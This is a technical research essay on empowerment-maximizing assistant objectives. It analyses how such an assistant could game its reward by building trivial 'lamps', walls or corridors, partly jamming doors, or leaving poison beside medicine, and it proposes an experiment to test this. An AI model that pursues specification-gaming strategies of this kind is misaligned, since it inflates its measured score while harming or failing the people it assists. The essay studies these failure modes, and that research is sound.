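### A variable name and an algorithm

Suppose a person is writing a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target. They might call the list "nums" or "values", which doesn't affect how the function works. They might also compare every pair of numbers or use a lookup table, which is much faster for long lists. If the two options in each choice are equally likely and the choices are independent, each choice carries 1 bit.

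With η = 0.32, Empower treats both choices as decision points. Either one lowers the continuation's probability to 0.5 or less, below the required 0.80, so the selected text ends before that choice. With η = 4, neither choice is enough to end the selection, and the assistant may guess both.

If there are 20 equally likely names, the choice of name carries 4.32 bits, while the choice of algorithm still carries 1 bit. At η = 4, Empower would therefore stop for the name but could continue through the choice of algorithm.

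This makes the assistant pause in the wrong places, but it doesn't create trivial options, because the person could already use any name and Empower only imitates existing programs. Training an assistant by trial and error to maximize the entropy of the person's next token would be riskier, because the assistant could increase that entropy by suggesting code with more things to name.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a way to separate the two bits. They divide the information that actions carry about outcomes into a part that reveals the person's goal and a part that the goal doesn't explain, which they call goal-blind influence. If the person's goal determines the algorithm and they pick the name at random, each part is 1 bit. If they follow a naming convention because colleagues will read the code, the goal determines the name too. We can't tell from the text alone which case applies.

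The same issue limits a reassuring result from Ji and colleagues. They prove that in discrete settings, including text, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward if the possible rewards vary equally in all directions. A programmer who cares about algorithms but not names violates this condition. They also prove that without the condition, a highly empowered state may offer no ability to adapt.

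### Would embeddings merge the two names?

EELMA is supposed to handle different descriptions of the same situation. To test this, Song and colleagues used a small language model to reword every observation in their two games. In the gridworld, EELMA's typical error was about the same with fixed wording (0.056 bits) as with varied wording (0.048 bits).

The evidence from the other game, Tower of Hanoi, is contradictory. The main results give a typical error of 0.127 bits when the wording varies, but an appendix reports that the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, against a true average of 0.295. An average can't be off by 0.27 bits if the typical error is 0.127, unless the two figures weight the game's states differently.

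An encoder could pass this test and still give different embeddings to programs that differ only in their variable names. The rewording in the test was random, so it carried no information about the agent's action, and the encoder lost nothing by ignoring it. But when a programmer chooses a name, the name in the later program reveals what they typed. Contrastive training rewards the encoder for keeping any detail that helps match an action to its outcome. After ideal training, an even choice between two names would score $\log_2(1/0.5)$, or 1 bit, the same as an even choice between two algorithms.

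A fixed encoder could merge the names by giving them identical vectors. But EELMA adjusts its encoder during training, and in one test this cut the error from 0.107 to 0.056 bits. The embeddings evidently kept the retail agents' error messages distinct, which is a practical warning.

EELMA might still miss the name for an unrelated reason. It compares each true outcome with outcomes from other episodes, in batches of 256. If the outcomes in a batch are all different programs, the text written so far is usually enough to identify the right one, so learning the name would help the encoder little. Learning the algorithm would also help little, so this effect doesn't separate trivial choices from important ones. There appears to be no published test of EELMA on code.

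### Using costs or program behaviour instead

Two methods from 2026 also look for decision points in code, without using empowerment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, analysed 3 million interactions with a coding assistant. In 61% of them, users either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected one that was more than 80% similar to what they went on to write. The proposed assistant leaves a blank at uncertain positions and continues after it. A blank is worthwhile when the probability of the best guess is below

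$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of filling a blank}}{\text{cost of correcting a wrong guess}}$$

This rule could separate the name from the algorithm if it accounted for the effort of correcting each one. Suppose correcting a name takes 1.5 times as much effort as filling a blank, and replacing an algorithm takes 20 times as much. The cut-offs are then 0.33 for the name and 0.95 for the algorithm. If each choice is between two equally likely options, the assistant should guess the name and leave the algorithm to the person. The basic theory in Zhu and colleagues gives every wrong token the same penalty, but they acknowledge that penalties vary with context.

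*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) uses the program's behaviour instead. A language model identifies what a request leaves open, such as whether a function may alter the list it receives. It then writes two versions of the code and an input on which they should differ. The system runs both versions on that input and rejects it if the results are the same.

Renaming "nums" to "values" inside the function doesn't affect its results, so the name would fail this test. But comparing every pair and using a lookup table also give the same answers, so the choice of algorithm would fail too, unless the test also measured running time.

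## Would an assistant multiply trivial options? The argument premise by premise

A coding assistant that only imitates finished programs can't add trivial choices to them. An assistant that learns by trial and error in a shared environment can change what a person's actions do, so it might learn to create differences that don't matter. The case for expecting this has five premises:

1. The objective scores only how well later states reveal the person's actions.
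2. The assistant can create traces that reveal them.
3. Trivial traces are often easier to create than useful effects, or more reliable.
4. Training finds these traces.
5. Nothing else in the setup penalizes them.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. Experiments bear on some of the premises, but the lamp example and all its calculations are derived from the definition of effective empowerment, not from measurements.

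### A boxed-in person and five lamps

A person stands in a grid cell with a box on each of its four sides. At each step they try to move left, right, forward or back, or do nothing, and all five actions are equally likely. Every attempt to move fails, so the next state is the same whatever they do, and their actions have 0 bits of influence on it.

An assistant could clear the boxes away. Each action would then lead to a different cell, and the mutual information between the action and the next state would be $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Or the assistant could leave the boxes in place and operate five lamps, one for each attempted action. The person still couldn't go anywhere, but the mutual information would also be 2.32 bits, because the lit lamp would show which action they had attempted.

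Real moves often fail. Suppose that after the assistant clears the boxes, 20% of the person's actions go wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the other four outcomes. Then

$$I = \log_2 5 - \left(0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.05}\right) = 2.32 - 1.12 = 1.20 \text{ bits}$$

The lamps don't fail, so they still give 2.32 bits, more than moving the boxes does. Doing both also gives 2.32 bits, because the lamps already fully reveal the action. An assistant that has the lamps working would therefore gain nothing by moving the boxes.

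The lamps could be anything that an assistant can change and that is part of the state, such as a block in an unused corner or a line in a log file.

### What the objective scores

The first premise nearly restates the definition of ESR. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds no other term to the reward, and the formula doesn't distinguish a lamp from a cell.

The same paper proves a link between effective empowerment and the person's reward, but the proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states. A person would then be as likely to want a particular lamp lit as to want to stand in a particular cell, so the assumption rules out trivial options. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that lamps that raise the score also help a person who doesn't care about them.

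The proof also assumes that the effects of actions fade. One step takes the horizon to infinity and treats the far-off state as independent of the current action, except through the person's goals. It follows that the person's influence can't exceed the information their actions carry about those goals. The bound doesn't cover a lamp that never goes out. A boxed-in person who doesn't care about lamps acts at random, so their actions carry 0 bits about their goals, but the lamp still gives them 2.32 bits of influence.

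A different problem arises if the state stores past actions, because every later state then contains a record of the current action, just as the simulated programmers' text kept every token they typed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions storing the history in the state as a technical convenience for the proof.

The boxed-in person would therefore have 2.32 bits of effective empowerment without any lamps or help. The assistant could raise the score only by leading the person into situations where their next action is harder to predict. This saturation removes the incentive to clear the boxes as well as the incentive to build lamps.

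A partial record gives nearly the same result. The Lunar Lander copilot described earlier received the player's last 20 inputs. If an ESR assistant used a similar state with γ = 0.9, 88% of the later states would fall within 20 steps of the action and still include it.

### Whether the assistant can create the traces

To light the right lamp, an assistant has to know what the person tried to do. ESR uses the person's actions to compute the reward, but its assistant chooses its action from the state alone, at the same time as the person chooses theirs. If a failed attempt doesn't change the state, the assistant can't respond to it. It could still prepare the surroundings in advance, for instance by placing a loose object on each side of the person so that each attempt knocks over a different one.

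Many practical assistants receive the person's input directly. A copilot reads the controls, and a coding assistant reads the keystrokes. However, if the state used for scoring keeps that input for a long time, the score is already close to its maximum. Lamps can add much to the score only when the assistant can see the action but the scored state would otherwise soon lose it. This condition is narrower than the premise suggests, but an ordinary design would meet it if the state included only the most recent input, which the assistant could then copy into something more lasting.

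The Overcooked assistant that followed the person to a pot and added an onion to the same pot shows that an assistant trained with ESR can learn to respond to what a person has just done and increase its effect. That response was at least relevant to cooking.

### How long a trace has to last

ESR samples a state a random number of steps ahead, so a trace that disappears quickly is worth much less than one that stays.

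Suppose γ = 0.9 and each move lasts for one step, after which the person is back in the starting cell and stays there. The later state has a 10% chance of coming from the one step when the move was visible. Otherwise the person is in the starting cell, just as if they had done nothing. The later position gives 0.19 bits of information about the action, even if moves never go wrong.

A lamp that shows only the person's latest action does even worse, because if the person keeps choosing among the five actions at random, a later choice soon replaces the earlier one.

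| What the action leaves behind | Information about the action in a later state |
|---|---|
| A lamp that the next action replaces | 0.03 bits |
| A move that the person reverses after one step | 0.19 bits |
| A move that lasts | 2.32 bits |
| A lamp that stays lit and keeps its meaning | 2.32 bits |

A lamp that stays lit therefore preserves more information about the person's actions than a move that the person later reverses. Ordinary walking also obscures earlier moves, because later steps change the person's position. On an open grid where the person makes two random moves, the final position carries only 1.22 bits of information about the first move, while a separate lamp for that first action would still carry 2.32 bits.

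Lasting traces need space, though, because information about independent actions adds up and the total can't exceed the display's capacity. Five on-off lamps hold at most 5 bits, and once all five are permanently lit, further attempts change nothing. Keeping each of the last ten actions readable would take 23.2 bits, which ten separate rows of lamps could hold. Two identical blocks on a 5-by-5 grid have at most 300 arrangements, or 8.2 bits, so small test environments leave an assistant little room to store such traces.

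The person's habits also matter, because lamps keep adding bits only if the person keeps doing things that their past behaviour doesn't predict. Suppose the person has one of four goals and keeps trying the same direction. The first lasting lamp reveals that direction and gives 2 bits. Anyone who sees the lamp can then predict the next attempt, so later attempts give 0 bits no matter how many lamps there are.

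### Whether trivial traces are easier

Reliability favours the lamps in the example because only the real moves go wrong. That assumption is plausible when a person's body or controls are unsteady, or when other people get in the way. It is less plausible when the assistant's own equipment is unreliable.

Opening one side of the cell lets an observer tell one action from the other four, which gives 0.72 bits. A single lamp for one action also gives 0.72 bits. The objective therefore doesn't favor either strategy early on, and the result depends on which is easier to do.

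In the ESR gridworld, the assistant can only move blocks one cell at a time, so shifting a block as a signal takes the same kind of action as shifting it out of the way. In a house, switching on a lamp is far easier than moving a wardrobe. But the assistant only has to clear a path once, while it has to operate the lamps after every action. If it also has other useful things to do, operating the lamps could take more time away from them than clearing the path would.

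The simulated ant learned poses more easily than running, but that comparison was about controlling a body. For assistants, the closest thing to evidence comes from retail agents whose failed tool calls produced many distinct error messages. The agents left those traces by accident and without extra effort. Whether trivial traces are generally easier to produce than useful effects depends on the environment, and there seems to be no systematic comparison.

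### Whether the encoders would learn the lamps

Training would have to teach ESR's encoders, the networks that turn states and actions into vectors, to represent the lamps, and teach the assistant's policy to operate them. There is much more evidence about encoders, because researchers have studied for years which features contrastive training favours.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure METRA later used, and it explains why such training can stop early. Once a powerful encoder has found one reliable difference between true and mismatched pairs, it can exaggerate that difference until the objective is nearly satisfied. Learning anything else then improves the objective very little. The paper's remedy was a Lipschitz limit like the one in LSD.

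In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) trained a model to match two altered versions of the same picture. They attached a random number to each picture and kept it identical in both versions. On a standard set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits of this random information were enough to make the model ignore the photographs completely. Changing the batch size or the exact contrastive loss didn't prevent this.

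The easy feature can also be a natural one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put two handwritten digits on one canvas, keeping one 20 pixels wide and enlarging the other. When both were 20 pixels wide, a simple classifier using the learned features recognized the fixed-size digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 20.3%, close to the roughly 17% achieved with an untrained network. With a different setting of the loss, it fell only to 39.9%. A model trained with labels stayed at about 99% throughout.

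*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen et al., 2024) found the same pattern with pictures and captions. The researchers wrote a unique number on each picture and added the same number to its captions. Two models trained on these pairs matched pictures to captions perfectly. When the researchers removed the numbers from the test, the score of VSE++, a small model trained from scratch, dropped to zero. CLIP, a large pretrained model, did worse than it had before the extra training, so that training had made it lose useful features.

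A control experiment supports this explanation. When only the pictures or only the captions carried numbers, the numbers couldn't help with matching, and performance barely changed. The numbers did harm when they showed which picture went with which caption, much as a lamp shows which action led to which state. Bleeker and colleagues also tried two published remedies. One makes the model reconstruct the caption, and the other disturbs whatever features the model currently relies on. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance.

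### Traces that last are especially easy to learn

Several studies of prediction over time suggest that a lamp that stays lit would be a particularly attractive feature for a model to learn. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) trained two contrastive architectures to predict later observations, and both concentrated on irrelevant noise. The noise persisted within a recording, which made the future easy to predict, and differed between recordings, which helped identify the right match.

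The effect isn't limited to contrastive prediction of this kind. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested models that predict future representations instead of future pixels, in scenes with a moving dot. The models located the dot well when the background noise changed at every step but failed when the noise was fixed. *Predictive Closure* (2026) cites a similar case in which a model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. Its explanation is that a fixed feature adds no uncertainty about the next observation, so including it doesn't make prediction harder.

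These results may not carry over directly to ESR, which subtracts a score that ignores the person's action from one that uses it. A lamp that was already lit before the person acted raises both scores equally, so its contribution cancels. A lamp raises the reward only when the person's current action determines whether it lights. But an already lit lamp can still take up capacity that the encoders might have used to learn where the person goes.

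There are also reasons to expect less suppression in ESR. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) confirms that more random bits make suppression worse but finds that larger representations make it milder. ESR gives each representation 100 numbers, which may be enough for a small gridworld. Chen and colleagues found that their random numbers hardly affected a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct its whole input. An assistant built on such a model might learn about both the lamps and the person's position.

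Changing which pairs the model compares can also help. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that the choice of true and mismatched pairs influences which features a model learns. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* draws the mismatched examples from the same recording, so that the persistent noise appears in all of them and can't identify the right one. Applied to ESR, this would make a long-lit lamp less useful to the encoders, but it would do the same to any lasting change the person wanted, such as a door left open.

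### The ceiling on the contrastive estimate

The estimate from InfoNCE, the loss that trains ESR's encoders, can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates in a batch, because identifying one candidate takes at most that much information. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the estimate is too low even when the true value is below that limit. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. Other estimators are also limited, since *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no reliable, assumption-free lower bound based on N samples can exceed $2\ln N + 5$ nats.

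The ceiling barely lowers the estimate for the lamps if the action is the only thing to learn. With 256 candidates, Ryu and colleagues' formula allows an estimate of up to 2.30 bits when the true value is 2.32 bits.

ESR's encoders, however, also use the starting state to identify the later one. Suppose the starting state alone carries 10 bits about the later state. With *K* candidates and a true value of *D* bits, the formula gives a limit of

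$$\log_2 K - \log_2\!\big(1 + (K-1)\,2^{-D}\big)$$

For *K* = 256, the limit is 7.68 bits when the encoders use only the starting state. If they also learn the lamps, *D* rises by 2.32 bits to 12.32, but the limit rises by only 0.25 bits to 7.93.

The same calculation applies to a useful effect that carries 2.32 bits, so the ceiling alone doesn't favour lamps. It weakens the training signal for everything that depends on the person's action, which probably makes ease of learning matter more. The experiments with random numbers and large digits suggest that training would then favour the simpler feature.

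The ceiling applies to the training objective, not directly to the assistant's reward. ESR's reward is a difference between learned scores, and those scores can be correct, up to a constant, with any batch size of two or more. In practice, however, scores that the training signal barely affects may stay inaccurate for a long time.

### Whether the policy would learn to operate them

The shortcut experiments gave each model a ready-made shortcut, but an assistant has to produce its own before the encoders have any lamps to learn from. It would first have to happen to switch a lamp in response to an action, often enough for the encoders to learn the pattern. The reward would then encourage it to do this more consistently, which would make the lamp easier for the encoders to learn.

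The outcome could depend on what the encoders happen to learn first. If they learned the person's movements first, the assistant might clear the boxes before it discovered the lamps.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that the estimated mutual information in its gridworld quickly became positive and stayed positive during training. The paper doesn't report how much of it came from the person's position and how much from the arrangement of the blocks. That breakdown would be the simplest check on whether ESR already creates trivial traces.

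### How assistance differs from skill discovery

The strongest reply to the argument is that information about one action can't exceed the uncertainty about that action, which is 2.32 bits in the example. If the person can move freely, their moves never fail, and the effects last, the real effects already reach this limit, so lamps add nothing. In skill discovery, an engineer can demand 30 or 100 distinguishable behaviours from a body that has only a few useful ones. When a person has five actions, the limit on what an assistant can gain at each step is much lower, which also restricts how many trivial options it can create.

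When real effects are noisy, short-lived or blocked, empowerment stays below the limit and lamps can make up the difference. In the example, lamps can add 1.12 bits when the boxes are cleared and the error rate is 20%, and all 2.32 bits when the person is fully boxed in. The incentive to add lamps is therefore strongest for the people who most need help. Because the limit applies to the total, lamps can also reach it on their own, which leaves no reward for real help.

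Another difference is that the person, not the optimizer, chooses the actions. A skill-learning agent can hold a strange pose because that makes its code easier to identify. A person has no reason to act in ways that raise the assistant's score. But the lamps in the example don't require any cooperation, because they respond to things the person was already trying to do.

A real person would eventually stop trying, which would make the assistant less likely to add lamps. If the boxed-in person does nothing 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the four directions, their actions carry at most 0.67 bits. If clearing the boxes would lead them to use all five actions equally again, it would give 1.20 bits even with the 20% error rate, so the assistant would choose that over lamps.

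The protection disappears if the training partner never gives up. The theory in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a person who responds to the assistant, but the Overcooked experiments replaced the person with a program that imitated recorded play. Such a program may keep walking into an obstacle much longer than a human would. An assistant could learn to use lamps with this partner and keep using them with real people.

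### Whether anything else would penalize them

ESR's only penalty for lamps is the time they take. AvE combines its empowerment bonus with a task reward, which could outweigh the bonus from lamps. In the example, the lamps give 1.12 bits more empowerment per step than clearing the boxes. If the designers reward useful movement by more than those 1.12 bits are worth, clearing the boxes scores higher.

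That remedy requires the designers to know that movement is useful. They might know this for a mobility aid but not for a general assistant. A small penalty for every action the assistant takes would require less knowledge of what is useful, and it would favour a path that stays clear over lamps that need constant attention. But it could also discourage useful help that takes many steps.

Some objectives avoid the problem because they don't reward influence on later states. Empower, the coding method from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, doesn't reward the assistant for making the person's next choice more visible, so the argument about traces probably doesn't apply to it.

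### Capability and harm to bystanders

A more capable assistant could create more kinds of traces, so the problem might grow with capability. The closest evidence is Yang and colleagues' study of bystanders, which varied what the assistant could do. A bystander's freedom isn't a trivial option, but the objective doesn't measure it, just as it doesn't measure the usefulness of a lamp.

The table shows the percentage of layouts in which each type of assistant disempowered the bystander, based on 100 layouts per type. The first two assistants each occupied a grid cell and could move only adjacent boxes, while the others had no body and could move any box.

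| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the empowerment objective, harm didn't rise steadily with capability. The increase from 43% to 56% wasn't statistically significant, but the drop from 56% to 31% was. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. Something similar could happen with lamps, because an assistant that can easily clear a path has less to gain from a substitute.

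The choice of objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. The researchers attribute the low rate of freezing under the empowerment objective to how they estimated empowerment. Their simulations assumed that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant's score already allowed for those movements and the assistant had less reason to stop the bystander from moving.

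Capable assistants could still do harm by neglect, however. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant with working lamps would likewise have no incentive to free the person it was supposed to help.

Lamps and rearranged boxes also don't count as separate outcomes in the study's estimate of empowerment, which records only where the user ends up after three steps. In the simulations, everyone else acts at random, so the assistant can't gain reward by responding to what the user does. The results therefore provide some evidence about how capability affects harm outside the objective, but they don't show how often an assistant would choose trivial traces when doing so increases its reward.

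### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have given an empowerment-maximizing assistant a choice between useful effects and trivial traces. A simple one could be based on the example of the boxed-in person.

A simulated person would start behind movable boxes, with goals scattered around the grid and no interest in lamps. The assistant could move a box, operate a lamp or wait. The state would show the person's latest attempted action for only one step, so the assistant could respond to it but would need a lamp to preserve it. Each attempt would have its own row of lamps, with enough rows to cover the horizon.

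The experimenters would vary how often real moves fail, how long lamps stay lit and how many steps it takes to clear a box. They would train some assistants on the exact mutual information, which can be computed in a small grid, and others on ESR's contrastive estimate. If both kinds chose lamps, the cause would be the objective. If only the ESR assistants did, the likely cause would be the encoders' tendency to learn easy features. Another group would have lamps that switch at random, to measure how much lamps interfere with the encoders when they carry no information about the person.

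The main results would be how often the person reached a goal, how many boxes the assistant cleared, and how much information the lamps and the person's position each gave about the person's actions. Some simulated people should give up after repeated failures, since a person who never gives up would make lamps look more attractive than they are. A final comparison would replace mutual information with a metric-aware objective that treats all lamp patterns as close together and distant cells as far apart.

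If the argument is right, assistants will switch from boxes to lamps as real moves become less reliable, and people will reach fewer goals even as their measured empowerment rises. If assistants kept clearing boxes when lamps scored clearly higher, that would mean training does not find the traces, and the fourth premise would fail in the setting most favourable to it.

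## Distances based on travel time when the assistant can change the environment

METRA rewards an agent for reaching states that are many steps apart in a world whose rules stay fixed. An assistant can change how long a journey takes, so it could raise such a score by making journeys longer. No published work appears to have trained an assistant on travel time between a person's outcomes. The formula, examples and numbers below are derived from the definitions, except for the results of named studies.

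### Replacing the divergence with a distance

Effective empowerment averages a Kullback–Leibler divergence over the person's actions. A metric-aware version puts a Wasserstein distance $\mathcal{W}_d$ in its place, where *d* is the distance between states:

$$\mathcal{E}_{d}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}_{a^H}\,\mathcal{W}_d\big(p(s^+ \mid s_t, a^H),\; p(s^+ \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

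If each action has only one possible result, the inner average is the mean distance between the results of two independent choices by the person. If the person's actions make no difference, this average is 0, however much the outcomes vary by chance. AvE's variance proxy lacks this property. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes skill-discovery methods that already use transport distances to measure diversity, including one that compares each skill with mixtures of the others.

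Temporal distance reverses the ranking in the example of the boxed-in person and the five lamps. Mutual information gave the lamps 2.32 bits and the cleared boxes only 1.20. If the assistant can change which lamp is lit in one step, any two lamp patterns are 1 step apart. Two independent choices among five actions differ 80% of the time, so the lamps score 0.8. Clearing the boxes scores 1.28, because most pairs of cells the person can reach in one move are 2 steps apart, and it still scores 0.96 with a 20% error rate.

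The advantage grows when the person can walk further, since the lamps stay 1 step apart. But temporal distance discounts the lamps because they switch quickly, not because they are trivial. A wardrobe in an unused room that takes 50 steps to move would count for 50.

### Four spots and some walls

A person stands in the middle of a large room and walks to one of four spots, *T* steps to the north, east, south or west, each equally often. Diagonal moves are allowed and take one step. Going from the north spot to the east spot therefore takes *T* diagonal steps, while going from north to south takes 2*T*. Four of the six pairs are neighbours and two are opposites, so the mean distance is

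$$\frac{4\cdot T + 2\cdot 2T}{6} = \frac{4T}{3}$$

Now the assistant builds walls that leave only four corridors and stop the person from cutting corners in the middle. Every journey between two spots has to pass through the centre, so every pair is 2*T* apart. The table shows the effect for *T* = 10. The score is lower than the mean distance because it includes cases where two independent choices are the same.

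| | Open room | Four corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the centre to any spot | 10 | 10 |
| Mutual information between choice and spot | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mean steps between different spots | 13.3 | 20 |
| Metric-aware score | 10 | 15 |

The walls raise the score by half, but they don't help the person reach any spot sooner, and they double the walk between neighbouring spots.

METRA's simplified objective has the same weakness. With four codes pointing north, east, south and west, the representations of the spots form a square. In the open room, the square's sides can't exceed *T*, so its corners can lie at most 0.71*T* from the centre. In the corridors, they can lie *T* from the centre, which raises the score by 41%.

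The gain depends on where the person wants to go. If they chose every reachable cell equally often, the corridors would lower the score from about 0.93*T* to 0.83*T*, because most of the room would be walled off. But thin walls could turn a room of 21 by 21 cells into one winding passage without removing any cells, raising the mean distance between two random cells from about 10 steps to 147. An assistant would earn that reward only if the objective's time horizon were long enough for the person to reach the distant cells.

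Counting reachable cells leads to the opposite conclusion about the corridors. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer and Malinowski, 2021) trained agents to maximize the number of states another agent can reach. Within 10 steps, an agent can reach 441 cells in the open room and 41 in the corridors, so this objective would favour leaving the room open. It would still count trivial differences between states if the state included them.

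Goal recognition design changes an environment so that an observer can tell sooner where someone is heading. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm that could block or unblock cells in small grids, much like adding or removing the walls discussed above, then had 200 online workers move to assigned goals. An observer could infer the goals most accurately in layouts designed with a model of how people actually move.

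*Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung and Roncone, 2024) compares a kitchen layout designed for predictability with one designed to minimize walking. In a test with 20 people, the predictable layout generally made their goals easier to infer than the layout that minimized walking, and people could still choose their goals.

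These studies suggest that mutual information can also reward an assistant for adding walls. If walls make a person's route reveal a two-way choice five steps sooner, effective empowerment with γ = 0.9 counts the full bit instead of discounting it to 0.59 bits. But the walls don't increase the total information, so the incentive to add them is weaker than with travel time.

### Who is allowed to remove the walls?

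Whether the assistant can change travel times depends on how they are defined. If the distance between two states is the fewest steps needed to get from one to the other when the person and the assistant cooperate perfectly, and the assistant can open a gap while the person walks, then the north and east spots are still *T* steps apart despite the walls. Walls that nobody can remove would still add distance.

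A learned distance is likely to behave differently, because METRA applies its single-step limit only to steps in its recorded experience. If the assistant never opens the walls, the data contain no route through them, and the learned distance is the same as if the walls were permanent. Park and colleagues state that METRA assumes fixed dynamics, and they leave changing dynamics to future work. While the assistant is still learning, the dynamics the person faces do change.

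### Making transitions rare

CSD's distance has a similar problem, because it shrinks as a transition becomes common. In a simulated kitchen, Park and colleagues found that the distance for opening a sliding cabinet fell once the robot could do it, and the robot moved on to lifting a kettle and opening a microwave. This helps a robot teach itself, but an assistant would get less reward for help that has become routine.

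Suppose a person tries a door 90% of the time, and the distance between "closed" and "open" is $-\log_2 p$, where *p* is how often the door ends up open. If the door always opens when tried, *p* is 0.9, the distance is 0.15 bits and the metric-aware score is 0.027. If the assistant jams the door on 59% of attempts, *p* falls to 0.37 and the distance rises to 1.44 bits. Trying the door opens it less often, but the score rises to 0.106, almost four times its earlier value. Jamming the door even more often would lower the score again, so an assistant that maximizes the score would block some attempts but not all of them.

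### Quick choices and irreversible ones

A sick person has two bottles within reach, one of medicine and one of poison. Drinking either takes one step. After recovering, the person could still drink the poison, so getting from "recovered" to "dead" takes one step. Getting back is impossible, so the return distance is infinite.

METRA's representation uses the smaller of the two distances. The choice between the bottles then counts for 1 step, the same as a choice between two lamps, while opposite spots in the 10-step room count for 20. An assistant using these distances could therefore prioritize how far a person can walk over a life-or-death choice.

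Park and colleagues suggest replacing METRA's symmetric distance with one that can differ by direction. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines such a distance, which also works in worlds with chance events. But if the score used the larger of the two directions' distances, an assistant could get an infinite score by putting poison within a person's reach, because a dead person can't return to being alive. The person wouldn't have to choose the poison often, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite.

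Permanent trivial marks have the same effect. If the assistant stamps a card red or blue depending on what the person does, and neither stamp can be removed, a red card can never become a blue one, or the reverse. METRA would place these outcomes at most 2 steps apart, because each is one step from the unstamped card and METRA's limit on distance ignores the direction of travel. A distance that respects direction would make them infinitely far apart. The log file described as a possible lamp in the previous section would be just as valuable if nobody could delete its lines.

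### Capping the distance

A cap removes the infinities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a smooth version when they penalize agents for disrupting their surroundings. In a deterministic world, their measure of how hard it is to get from *x* to *y* is

$$1 - \gamma^{N(x,y)}$$

where *N* is the smallest number of steps. It runs from 0 for the same state to 1 for a state that is out of reach forever.

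This doesn't remove the reward for building corridors. With *T* = 10, the walls still raise the score by 46% if γ = 0.99, or by 21% if γ = 0.9. A hard cap at 10 steps would remove this reward, because all four spots are already at least 10 steps apart in the open room. But the assistant would then gain nothing by giving the person access to places further apart than that.

The cap also determines how much irreversible outcomes matter. Suppose the person drinks the poison by mistake 1% of the time. Two independent choices then differ about 2% of the time, so with a cap of 1,000 steps the bottles score 19.8. The open room scored 10, so the assistant would have a reason to keep the poison beside the medicine. With a cap of 100, the bottles score about 2.

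A capped distance can also be the same for a small irreversible change as for a large one. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on unreachability is the same whether an agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one of their gridworlds, an agent could push a box into a corner, where it could never be recovered, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere safer. Agents with this penalty pushed the box into the corner under every baseline the researchers tried.

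Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over all states how much harder each has become to reach, and it led agents to take the safer path. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) groups it with other measures that compare what is attainable from two situations. The same idea could measure the distance between a person's outcomes by comparing which states remain reachable from each. If the measure ignores travel time, switchable lamps and corridors both score 0, because every outcome leaves the same states reachable. The poison scores highly because it makes almost all of them unreachable.

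However, reversible choices, such as where to walk, would also score 0, so the assistant would gain nothing by widening them. Permanent marks would create an even worse problem. Suppose a living person could bring about *n* different situations. After a red stamp, all of them include a red card, and after a blue stamp, they all include a blue one. The two stamps therefore differ in about 2*n* reachable situations, while medicine and poison differ in about *n*. If all situations have equal weight, the choice of stamp colour counts for about twice as much as the choice between medicine and poison.

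### Measuring distance in the original environment

Another fix is to measure distances on a map of the environment as it was before the assistant acted. New walls then don't raise the score, because the map still shows an open room. The assistant can raise the score only by letting the person's choices lead to places that are further apart on that map. For example, a moving walkway that doubled the person's speed would double the score, because the person could reach spots 20 steps away in the time they used to need for 10.

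A locked door causes trouble for this repair. If the original map has no route into a room, the room is infinitely far away, and opening the door earns an infinite score whether it leads to a hospital or a broom cupboard. Setting missing distances to 0 would earn the assistant nothing for opening it. Lamps can also become a problem again if only the assistant can switch them, because a map that leaves out the assistant has no route between lamp patterns, which makes them infinitely far apart.

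Designers could update the map after the door opens by keeping the shortest travel time recorded so far for each journey. The new room would then be a finite distance away, and walls added later still couldn't increase distances on the map. But removing original walls would permanently shorten those distances. In a room that began with four corridors, removing the corridor walls would cut the score from 15 to 10, so the assistant would have a reason to leave them in place.

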